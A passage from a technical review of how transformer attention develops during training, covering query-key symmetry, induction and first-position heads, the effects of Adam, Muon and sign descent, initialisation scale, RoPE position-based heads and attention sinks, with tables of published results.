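where x_i and x_j are the representations of the two tokens. Each time token j serves as context for predicting token i, the target, training adds a multiple of x_i x_jᵀ to W. (This treats the query token as the target. In an actual next-token model, the query token is the one just before the target.)

In masked training, either token in a pair can help predict the other. For example, "cat" helps predict "mat" in one text, and "mat" helps predict "cat" in another. If both directions contribute about equally to W, it becomes symmetric, so the tokens give each other equal logits.

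In next-token training, a token can be context only for tokens that come after it. The second token in a text of ten is context for eight later tokens, but has only one token of context when it is the target. The balance between these two roles depends on where in a text a token tends to occur. Frequency doesn't affect the balance, because a token that occurs twice as often takes both roles twice as often.

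Saponati and colleagues conclude that next-token training makes a few columns of W much longer than the rest, which would give the corresponding coordinates of the key token's representation a large influence on the logits. Their proof doesn't establish this. In any square matrix, the squared lengths of the columns and of the rows have the same sum, so the columns can't outgrow the rows on average. By the proof's formulas, a context token lengthens all columns equally but some rows more than others, which would produce long rows instead.

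The evidence for long columns therefore comes from measurements. The symmetry score is positive for symmetric matrices and close to zero for random ones. The directionality score is −1 if all the unusually long rows and columns are columns, and +1 if they are all rows. The table gives medians over the layers of each model:

| Model | Training task | Symmetry | Directionality |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | masked | 0.77 | −0.79 |
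| BERT-base | masked | 0.51 | −0.08 |
| RoBERTa-large | masked | 0.47 | −0.06 |
| ModernBERT-base | masked | 0.18 | −0.04 |
| GPT-2 | next token | 0.15 | −0.58 |
| LLaMA2-13B | next token | 0.17 | −0.15 |
| Mistral-7B | next token | 0.00 | −0.58 |
| LLaMA3.1-405B | next token | 0.03 | −0.17 |

Symmetry separates the two groups well, with a slight overlap around ModernBERT. Directionality separates them less reliably. BERT-tiny has the most extreme directionality score of all the language models measured, even though it was trained to predict masked tokens. The paper also lists two different directionality scores for LLaMA3-8B, −0.65 and 0.01. The symmetry formula as printed has a maximum of 2 instead of the stated 1, so comparing models' symmetry scores is safer than relying on the absolute values.

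Saponati and colleagues then trained the same 12-layer architecture on both tasks with the same data. The scores for symmetry and long columns both started near zero. The symmetry score rose more in masked training, and the long-column score rose more in next-token training, so the task itself must cause much of the difference.

These scores describe whole matrices and don't identify which tokens receive attention. They are still relevant to the model of Chen and colleagues, in which the early logits have the form C π_i π_j, so the logit from token i to token j equals the logit from j to i. Trained next-token models show little of this symmetry, but Chen and colleagues predict it only early in training.

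### When heads specialise

An induction head finds an earlier copy of the current token and attends to the token that followed it. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) tracked such heads in three models with about a billion active parameters: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, which sends each token through only some of its MLPs. Xu used 2,000 artificial texts of 256 tokens. Each contained a random pair of tokens A and B and ended with a second A, so an induction head should attend from the final A to B. Xu divided each head's attention on B by its average attention on other positions, at about ten checkpoints per model.

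A head's ratio is 1 if its attention is uniform. The table follows the head in Pythia 1B that ended with the highest ratio, along with the share of all heads that give the first position at least 30 times as much attention as other positions:

| Training tokens (billions) | Ratio for the induction head | Share of first-position heads |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 3.9 | 0% |
| 6.3 | 172 | 11% |
| 21 | 151 | 30% |
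| 80 | 148 | 46% |
| 300 | 182 | 58% |

The induction head's ratio was 1.0 up to 0.13 billion tokens. It later rose from 3.9 to 172, which means that the logit of B went from about 1.4 above the others to about 5.1 above them, giving B roughly 40 per cent of the attention. The theories of unstable directions predict this long wait followed by a fast rise, but the checkpoints are too far apart to show whether the growth was exponential.

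Other measurements agree on the timing. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) examined seven Pythia models at eight checkpoints and found that induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, or after about 2 billion tokens. Xu separately measured a head with a ratio of 125 at that step. Function-vector heads, which extract the task from a few examples in the text, appeared around step 16,000 and strengthened gradually until the end of training.

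First-position heads became common much later than induction heads appeared. In OLMo 1B, first-position heads rose from 7 to 70 per cent of all heads between 117 and 264 billion tokens, while three induction heads were already present at 23 billion. In OLMoE, induction heads were present at the first checkpoint, after 20 billion tokens, but first-position heads did not make up half of all heads until 419 billion. No head in the two lowest layers of any model became a first-position head.

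Most of the simplified theories leave out position, so they make no prediction about these heads, but the heads can still complicate tests of the theories. A head that gives most of its attention to the first position has low entropy whatever tokens the text contains. Average entropy can fall because of such heads, without any shift from common tokens to distinct ones. This is another reason to be cautious about Tian and colleagues' entropy measurements on OPT and Pythia in *JoMA*.

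Heads can also lose a pattern they have learned. In OLMoE, the two strongest induction heads at the first checkpoint had ratios of 165 and 156 but ended at 3 and 1, while another rose from 25 to 165. In each of the three models, only about a third of the heads that were in either the first or the final set of induction heads were in both. First-position heads never dropped out. Theories of a single head can't predict that one head will lose a pattern while another gains it. In *Scan and Snap*, for example, the leading token stays ahead.

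Because of this turnover, selecting a head from the finished model and tracing it back through training leaves out any head that was important only early on. *Copying Before Suppression* selected its head this way. In its model with 160 million parameters, the head's attention on its target fell from 4.7 per cent at step 512 to 0.9 per cent at step 2,000, then jumped to 85 per cent over the next thousand steps. That jump corresponds to a rise of about 6.4 in the target's logit relative to the others.

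*Time Course MechInterp* (2025) reports a similar mix of growth and turnover in OLMo-7B. General-purpose heads appeared first, heads that retrieve specific facts appeared later, and many heads switched roles during training.

The share of heads that specialise is less clear. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) found specialised functions in 17 to 19 per cent of heads in three models with 124 to 410 million parameters, and described this share as constant across sizes. But it classified only the top-ranked 21 per cent of heads in each model, so the share could not have exceeded 21 per cent, and this cut-off may explain much of its constancy.

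### What early attention does in upper layers

In the one-layer theories, attention becomes useful only after the output weights have separated the tokens. In a deep model, the upper layers also depend on the lower layers' output, which is still changing early in training. *Learning Less Is More* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined this in 20-layer models with 270 million parameters, trained on 2.5 billion tokens.

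After 3 per cent of training, or 75 million tokens, attention in the upper half of the model was already concentrated. To measure how much the model depended on this, Zhu and colleagues set the queries and keys in those layers to zero, which makes attention uniform. This raised perplexity, the exponential of the loss, by 82 at that point in training and by 146 at the end. The final perplexity was about 27, so the rise at the end corresponds to an increase of about 1.9 in the loss. In the small TinyStories model of Im and colleagues, removing the predicted pattern from one attention matrix hardly changed the loss. The two interventions differ, but the contrast suggests that selective attention matters far more in a deep model than one would expect from the first updates.

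Zhu and colleagues then cut the learning rate of the query and key matrices in the upper layers to a quarter for the early part of training. Attention in those layers became concentrated after 20 per cent of training instead of 3 per cent. This agrees with the one-layer prediction that slower learning of queries and keys keeps attention spread out longer.

The delay also lowered the model's final perplexity from 26.8 to 26.3. Halving the learning rate of all weights raised perplexity to 31.4, so slower training in general can't explain the improvement. According to Zhu and colleagues, without the delay, the upper layers settle on features that the lower layers have not finished learning. A theory of one-layer models can't predict this problem, because those models have no lower layers.

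The benefit nearly disappeared (0.02) in a model built like LLaMA, mainly because that model uses a different MLP, which multiplies two transformed copies of its input. With this MLP, attention in the upper layers was less concentrated at the start, so slowing it down helped less.

### Predictions about particular tokens

The evidence from larger models is uneven:

| Prediction | Closest evidence in larger models | Result |
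|---|---|---|
| The first attention pattern follows the corpus formula | Pythia-1.4B checkpoints | Strong early agreement outside the first layer, but token representations may explain part of it |
| Attention changes after the output weights | Repetitive output and nearly parallel representations early in Pythia and OLMo | Consistent, but indirect |
| Slower query-key learning keeps attention spread out | Upper layers of a 270-million-parameter model | Supported |
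| Attention narrows and then widens | OPT and Pythia checkpoints | Weak support |
| Logits keep growing late in training | Pythia-12B and other models | Supported for the most concentrated heads |
| Attention moves from common to distinct tokens | Measurements of entropy, which don't identify tokens | Not directly tested |
| Attention turns to the most frequent token, then away from it | A few examples in one-layer models | Not tested in these larger models |
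| Rare tokens take longer to learn their attention patterns | Order in which models learn to predict tokens | Consistent, but indirect |

The predictions about frequent, rare, common and distinct tokens have the least support. The papers by Xu and by Zhu and colleagues report attention by head, layer or position, but not separately for frequent and rare key tokens. The evidence on real text for the cycle around the most frequent token comes from the one-layer runs by Chen and colleagues.

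*Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) comes closest to testing the effect of frequency. It estimated when a language model learns to predict each token and found that the model learns frequent tokens first and rare ones substantially later, across the whole range of frequencies. This fits the slower learning that Huang, Cheng and Liang derived for rare query tokens. But a rare token's output weights also get fewer useful updates, so a model would probably learn to predict it later even if the token's attention developed as fast as a frequent token's.

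## What do optimisers, starting scale and position information change?

Most of the theories assume plain gradient descent, but developers usually train large language models with Adam or a related optimiser. Developers also start from larger random weights than many of the theories allow, and their models have access to each token's position. All three differences can affect which tokens attract attention or how fast they do so.

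### How Adam narrows the frequency gap

Plain gradient descent moves a parameter in proportion to its gradient. Adam keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient and its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second to set the step. If the gradient stays about the same from step to step, this ratio is close to 1 or −1, however small the gradient is. Sign gradient descent, a simplified stand-in for Adam, uses only the sign of each parameter's gradient, so every parameter moves by the same amount at each step.

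Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, illustrate the effect with a loss that has one term per token, weighted by frequency. For two tokens with frequencies 0.99 and 0.01, it is

L = 0.99 · w₁²/2 + 0.01 · w₂²/2

Both parameters start at 1 and should reach 0. With a step size of 1, gradient descent multiplies the frequent token's parameter, w₁, by 0.01 at each step and the rare token's, w₂, by 0.99, so w₁ falls below 0.1 after one step and w₂ after 230. A larger step size helps little, because w₁ diverges once the step size exceeds about 2. Under sign descent with a step size of 0.01, both parameters reach 0.1 after 90 steps, so token frequency no longer affects how fast they fall. But once they get close to zero, they jump back and forth around it unless the step size shrinks.

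With small batches, Adam removes only part of the gap in learning speed between rare and common tokens. Suppose a rare token's parameter has a gradient g in one batch out of 100 and zero in the rest. Its average gradient is 0.01g and its average squared gradient is 0.01g², so Adam's average step is 0.01/√0.01, or a tenth of the full size. By this rough calculation, a hundredfold difference in frequency produces a tenfold difference in learning speed.

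Kunstner and colleagues trained the smallest GPT-2 model on WikiText-103 and sorted the next tokens by frequency into ten groups, each covering about a tenth of the data. Stochastic gradient descent barely reduced the loss on the rarest groups, while Adam reduced it in every group. To check that frequency was the cause, they took a dataset of handwritten digits, with ten classes of about 5,000 images each, and added about 10,000 rare classes of five images each. Gradient descent made almost no progress on the rare half of the data, while Adam learned both halves. This happened even when each step used all the data, so rare classes missing from some batches can't explain the difference.

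In *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models*, Kunstner and Bach (2025) calculate how the gap between the two methods depends on vocabulary size. Their linear model predicts the next token from the current one, and token frequencies follow Zipf's law, so the kth most common token has a frequency proportional to 1/k. The number of steps gradient descent needs to reach a small error grows almost in proportion to vocabulary size. For sign descent, it grows only with the square root of vocabulary size, which they estimate makes sign descent about 100 times faster at common vocabulary sizes. This advantage depends on Zipf's law. If frequencies fell as 1/k², the number of steps for gradient descent would not depend on vocabulary size, and sign descent would scale worse.

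### Why the query and key matrices benefit less

These results concern next-token prediction, where each next token has its own output weights. Sign descent would have a similar effect on attention in a theory with a separate logit for every pair of tokens. Every logit with a nonzero gradient would move at the same speed, which would remove the early slowdown that Huang, Cheng and Liang derived for rare query tokens.

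In a real transformer, all tokens share the query and key matrices. Frequent and rare tokens contribute to the gradient of the same entry, and Adam rescales only the sum of their contributions. If frequent tokens contribute 0.99 towards raising an entry and rare tokens contribute 0.01 towards lowering it, Adam raises the entry by a full-sized step.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, prove a related result for a single matrix that stores K facts of varying frequency. Sign descent learns all the facts equally well if each has its own coordinates. If the facts share coordinates, one fact can become almost certain while the probability of another falls towards zero as K grows. Muon avoids this imbalance in both cases because it equalises updates across the independent directions of a matrix instead of across its entries.

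They also trained a language model with 160 million parameters, using Muon for some weights and Adam for the rest. The losses after 10,000 steps were:

| Weights trained with Muon | Validation loss |
|---|---|
| None | 3.92 |
| Query and key matrices | 3.89 |
| Matrices that determine what attention passes on | 3.76 |
| The same matrices and the MLPs | 3.59 |
| All of the above | 3.57 |

Switching only the query and key matrices to Muon gave about 9 per cent of the full improvement. The same change also helped little with questions about rarely mentioned people, in a test covering more than 200,000 fictional people, some of whom appeared far more often in the training data than others. So unequal learning speeds seem to matter most in the weights that store associations. Attention involving rare tokens could still benefit indirectly, because attention depends on what those weights have learned.

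### Four stages under sign gradient descent

Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one that proposed the token-priority graph, track attention itself in *On the Optimization and Generalization of Two-Layer Transformers with Sign Gradient Descent*. Each input in their model consists of a signal vector and a noise vector. The signal is the same in every example except for its sign, which gives the correct class. The noise is random and differs in every example. The query, key and value matrices start from small random values, and the final layer is fixed.

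A logit is a sum of products, each of one query coordinate and the matching key coordinate. In a run of 2,000 steps, these coordinates went through four stages:

1. **Steps 0 to 2.** The value matrices begin to memorise the noise in the training examples. The queries and keys barely move.
2. **Steps 2 to 10.** The query and key coordinates for the noise take on matching signs. At the start, the signs matched in 1,035 of 2,000 cases, about as often as by chance. By step 10 they matched in 1,967.
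3. **Steps 10 to 40.** The coordinates for the signal start to grow. Their signs follow the majority of the noise coordinates, and the query and key end up with opposite signs.
4. **Steps 40 to 2,000.** The attention that the noise vector gives to the signal falls to almost zero. Some of the noise coordinates then change sign to match the query's signal coordinate.

The noise vector's logit for itself rises because matching signs give positive products, while the signal vector's logit for itself falls because opposite signs give negative ones. Both vectors eventually attend almost entirely to the noise. The model fits its training examples, but its loss on new ones stays high.

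During the first three stages, all attention weights stay close to 1/2. The value matrices therefore learn before attention becomes selective, as in the theories based on gradient descent. The growth that follows differs because, under sign descent, query and key coordinates grow by a fixed amount per step, so the logits grow with the square of the number of steps.

This also makes the size of the random start less important. Near a saddle point, gradient flow reaches a displacement of 0.1 in 60 per cent less time when it starts from 0.001 than when it starts from 0.000001. With steps of fixed size, the difference is only 1 per cent. The long plateaus predicted by the small-start theories might therefore be shorter under Adam. But Chen and Luo saw a long plateau with AdamW, a variant of Adam, so sign descent may be too simple a model. For example, when the true gradient is tiny, random variation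 between batches can determine the sign of the measured gradient.

The noise vector resembles a word that occurs only once in a corpus. *Scan and Snap* also predicts that attention can move to such a word by coincidence. However, Li and colleagues assume that the noise is far stronger than the signal, by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square of the number of training examples. Their inputs are modelled on images, and they leave language to future work.

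Adam went through similar stages in their experiments, but with common momentum settings the query coordinates did not make the final sign change. On noisy images of digits, gradient descent consistently had a lower test loss than sign descent or Adam. The optimiser can therefore affect the final attention pattern as well as how fast training reaches it, as the Adam run on the 30-token data in *Scan and Snap* also suggested.

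### Adding a preferred direction to the queries

Rotating all queries and keys together leaves every logit unchanged, but it can change how an optimiser behaves. Silverstein and colleagues break this rotational symmetry by adding a random vector b to every query in a head. They draw a new b for each batch, with a mean of 0.5 in every coordinate, and use the mean once training is over. They add similar vectors to the values. The query vector changes the logit to

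z_ij = (q_i + b) · k_j / √d

The new term, b · k_j / √d, doesn't depend on the query token. A head can therefore give a token more attention from every query by turning the token's key towards b.

They trained models with 124 million parameters on 500 million tokens of educational web text, using four optimisers. Energy Conserving Descent imitates motion without friction, and SOAP is an adaptive method that uses more memory. The table gives the best validation loss from two runs:

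| Optimiser | Ordinary attention | With added vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Energy Conserving Descent | 3.93 | 3.35 |
| Gradient descent with momentum | 3.84 | 3.67 |
| AdamW | 3.38 | 3.53 |
| SOAP | 3.49 | 3.33 |

Only AdamW did worse. It rescales each coordinate separately, so its path already depends on how the queries and keys are rotated, and it has less to gain from the change. The benefit also depends on the activation function in the MLPs. With a more common one, the improvement for Energy Conserving Descent shrank from about 0.5 to 0.03.

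The added vector, b, shows which tokens a head favours regardless of the query. In one first-layer head, the keys closest to b belonged to words that often open a sentence, such as "Considering", "Given" and "Overall". The keys pointing most directly away from b belonged to word fragments such as "oll" and "oj". Across 12 models trained with Energy Conserving Descent, heads favoured sentence openers in all 12 and question words in 11, and suppressed encoding errors and similar junk text in 11. These classes differ in both usefulness and frequency, so the result can't separate the effects of frequency and co-occurrence. The measurement used plain token embeddings, but keys in upper layers depend on context, so the evidence is most direct for the first layer.

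### Does a smaller start produce the predicted stages?

The term "small initialisation" can mislead because practitioners also use it for a standard recipe, which *Pangu Ultra* (2025) gives as a standard deviation of √(2/(5d)), where d is the width of the model. For a width of 2,048, this is 0.014. *Pangu Ultra*'s own scheme, √(1/(2dL)) for a model with L layers, gives 0.003 at the same width with 24 layers. The theory of Chen and colleagues instead describes the limit in which the standard deviation goes to zero.

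In *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models*, Hang, Yao and colleagues (2026) compared two scales for the initial weights in models with 0.1 to 1.5 billion parameters. The usual scale was 1/√d and the small one 1/d, where d is the model's width, which gives 0.022 and 0.0005 for a width of 2,048. At that width, with normalised inputs, a typical initial attention logit has a magnitude of about 1 at the usual scale and about 0.0005 at the small one, so only the small scale makes attention almost exactly uniform at the start.

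When the weights started small, the query matrix in the first layer condensed early in training. Its rows lined up in a few groups, and its stable rank dropped steeply before rising again. This resembles the predicted sequence, in which weights first share a few directions and later develop new ones. At the usual starting scale, stable rank started high and declined slowly, with no condensed phase. A matrix in the first MLP behaved the same way.

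The comparison may exaggerate the difference, because stable rank is calculated from weights that include the random initial values. For a square query matrix of width 2,048 at the usual starting scale, stable rank begins at about 512, and a learned change of size 1 along a single direction would barely alter it. At the small scale, the same change would reduce stable rank to about 2. The random weights at the usual scale could therefore hide a similar early change. Subtracting the initial matrix and measuring only the learned change would be a fairer test.

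These measurements also don't show whether attention turns first to the most frequent token. In the theory of Chen and colleagues, that depends on differences in embedding length. Layer normalisation might not remove these differences early in training, because it divides by √(v + ε), where v is the average squared entry of a representation and ε is a small constant, often 0.00001. With the small start and a width of 2,048, v is only about 0.0000002, much smaller than ε. By a rough calculation, an embedding nine times as long as another would still be about five times as long after normalisation. The frequency mechanism could therefore survive in a model with layer normalisation until the representations grow enough that v is no longer small compared with ε.

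Hang and colleagues reduced ε to 10⁻¹², which would remove nearly all of this difference. This lowered the loss of a 1.5-billion-parameter model by about 0.038 with the small starting scale and by 0.001 with the usual one. An even smaller starting scale made the final loss worse. Each layer adds its output to the representation it receives, and below a scale of 1/d these additions are too small to change it much early in training. The small-scale limit in which the theory is exact is therefore a poor setting for training a deep model.

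*Dispersion Loss Counteracts Embedding Condensation and Improves Generalization in Small Language Models* (2026) uses "condensation" in a different sense, for a tendency of different tokens' representations to become alike as they pass through the layers. In checkpoints of the language model Olmo-3 7B, this tendency was strongest before training began, and training counteracted it. In the small-start theory, condensation is instead a result of training.

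### Heads that attend by distance

Some heads in trained models hardly distinguish between tokens. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, looked for heads that give at least 10 per cent of their attention, on average, to the position a fixed number of steps back. Under uniform attention, the average would be about 0.15 per cent in their texts of 6,000 tokens. They found such heads for distances of zero to four in Qwen2.5-7B, Llama3-8B and Gemma-7B. The pattern persisted, often at similar or greater strength, when they replaced the texts with random tokens, so it doesn't depend on what the tokens mean.

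All three models use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which splits each query and key into pairs of coordinates. It rotates every pair by an angle equal to the token's position times a fixed frequency θ, with a different frequency for each pair. Leaving out the factor √d, the logit becomes

z_ij = Σ_l A_l cos(θ_l (i − j) + φ_l)

where l runs over the pairs. The strengths A_l and phases φ_l normally depend on the two tokens. In these heads, however, the queries and keys before rotation are nearly the same for every token. A_l and φ_l are then nearly constant, and the logit depends only on the distance i − j.

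For example, three pairs of strength 1 could have frequencies of 1, 0.5 and 0.1, and phases that make every cosine equal to 1 at a distance of one token. The logit is then 3 for the previous token, 2.4 for the token two steps back and 0.04 for the token four steps back. The slowest pair contributes almost the same amount at all three distances, so the two faster ones create the peak. In the three language models, removing some of the high frequencies likewise weakened the pattern most, and removing low ones weakened it least.

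The queries and keys are very similar even though the tokens' representations differ. In the first layers of Llama3-8B and Gemma-7B, this is because all token embeddings share a component, which the query and key matrices pick out while largely discarding the rest. Cheng and colleagues attribute the similarity in Qwen2.5-7B to large constant vectors that the model adds to every query and key.

The embeddings in the small-start theory are parallel too, but their lengths depend on token frequency. In the distance-based heads, even the lengths vary little, with a standard deviation of at most 12 per cent of the mean. Swapping two tokens in a text therefore hardly changes the logits. These heads have learned to distinguish positions, but they treat different tokens almost alike.

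Cheng and colleagues also prove that gradient descent can produce such a head in a two-layer transformer. They give every token a shared component and a component of its own, and let the first layer use only the shared one. This layer learns to attend to the previous position, and the second layer then learns to match tokens. Together, the two layers form an induction head. The first layer's head can't become token-specific only because the setup prevents it from using the tokens' own components. The proof also assumes that the layers are trained one after the other, so it doesn't show that position-based attention would develop first if they were trained together.

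### How position and token identity compete

Position and token identity can both contribute to a logit. Suppose distance adds 5 to the previous position's logit, and token identity adds 2 to the logit of a matching token further back. If the logits are otherwise equal, the previous position gets e³, or about 20, times as much attention. Token identity substantially affects where the head attends only if its contribution is comparable to that of position.

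A head's early preference for one position can also slow its later learning about tokens, because the gradient on an attention logit is proportional to the attention weight. With 100 positions and uniform attention, each weight is 0.01. If 99 per cent of the attention goes to the previous position, the other weights average about 0.0001. For the same difference in contributions, the gradient on the logit of a useful token with that weight is about 100 times smaller. Another head in the same layer could still learn to attend to the token.

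RoPE can reduce the competition between position and meaning by using different frequencies for each. According to Cheng and colleagues, earlier research on Gemma-7B found that high frequencies support position-based heads, while low frequencies carry information about meaning. Low frequencies can do this because they rotate slowly with distance, so a match between two tokens gives a similar logit whether they are near or far apart.

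A transformer can also learn about position without positional encodings, because the causal mask lets each position attend to a different set of earlier positions. Zuo and Guerzhoy trained six-layer models to add three-digit numbers, a task in which the order of the digits matters. The models averaged 99.6 per cent accuracy without positional encodings and 100 per cent with them. Removing the residual connections from the fourth layer reduced average accuracy to 69 per cent in the models without positional encodings, but it stayed above 99 per cent in the models that had them. The residual connections may help to preserve information about position, but they also make training easier, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

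### Why the first token attracts attention

Many heads attend strongly to the first token, a pattern known as an attention sink. Neither frequency nor co-occurrence explains it well. Suppose every 1,000-token text begins with the same special marker. The marker makes up only 0.1 per cent of the tokens, so it is far from the most frequent. It also appears before every possible next token, so it is a common token in the sense of *Scan and Snap* and should lose attention.

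The first position is unusual under a causal mask because every query token can attend to it and its representation doesn't depend on any other token. A head can therefore use it in the same way in every text. Heads may do so because softmax makes attention weights sum to one, so attention must go somewhere even when no token has useful information.

An experiment by Hang and colleagues fits this explanation. They added a gate that can scale down a head's output, so the head can contribute little regardless of which tokens it attends to. In models with the small starting scale, the gate sharply reduced attention to the first token. It also lowered the loss by about 0.047, compared with 0.004 at the usual scale.

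The starting scale affects the sink. In models with 1.5 billion parameters and no gates, the small starting scale raised the first token's average share of attention by about 11 percentage points. So although a smaller starting scale makes attention more uniform at the beginning of training, it can leave more attention on a single position at the end.
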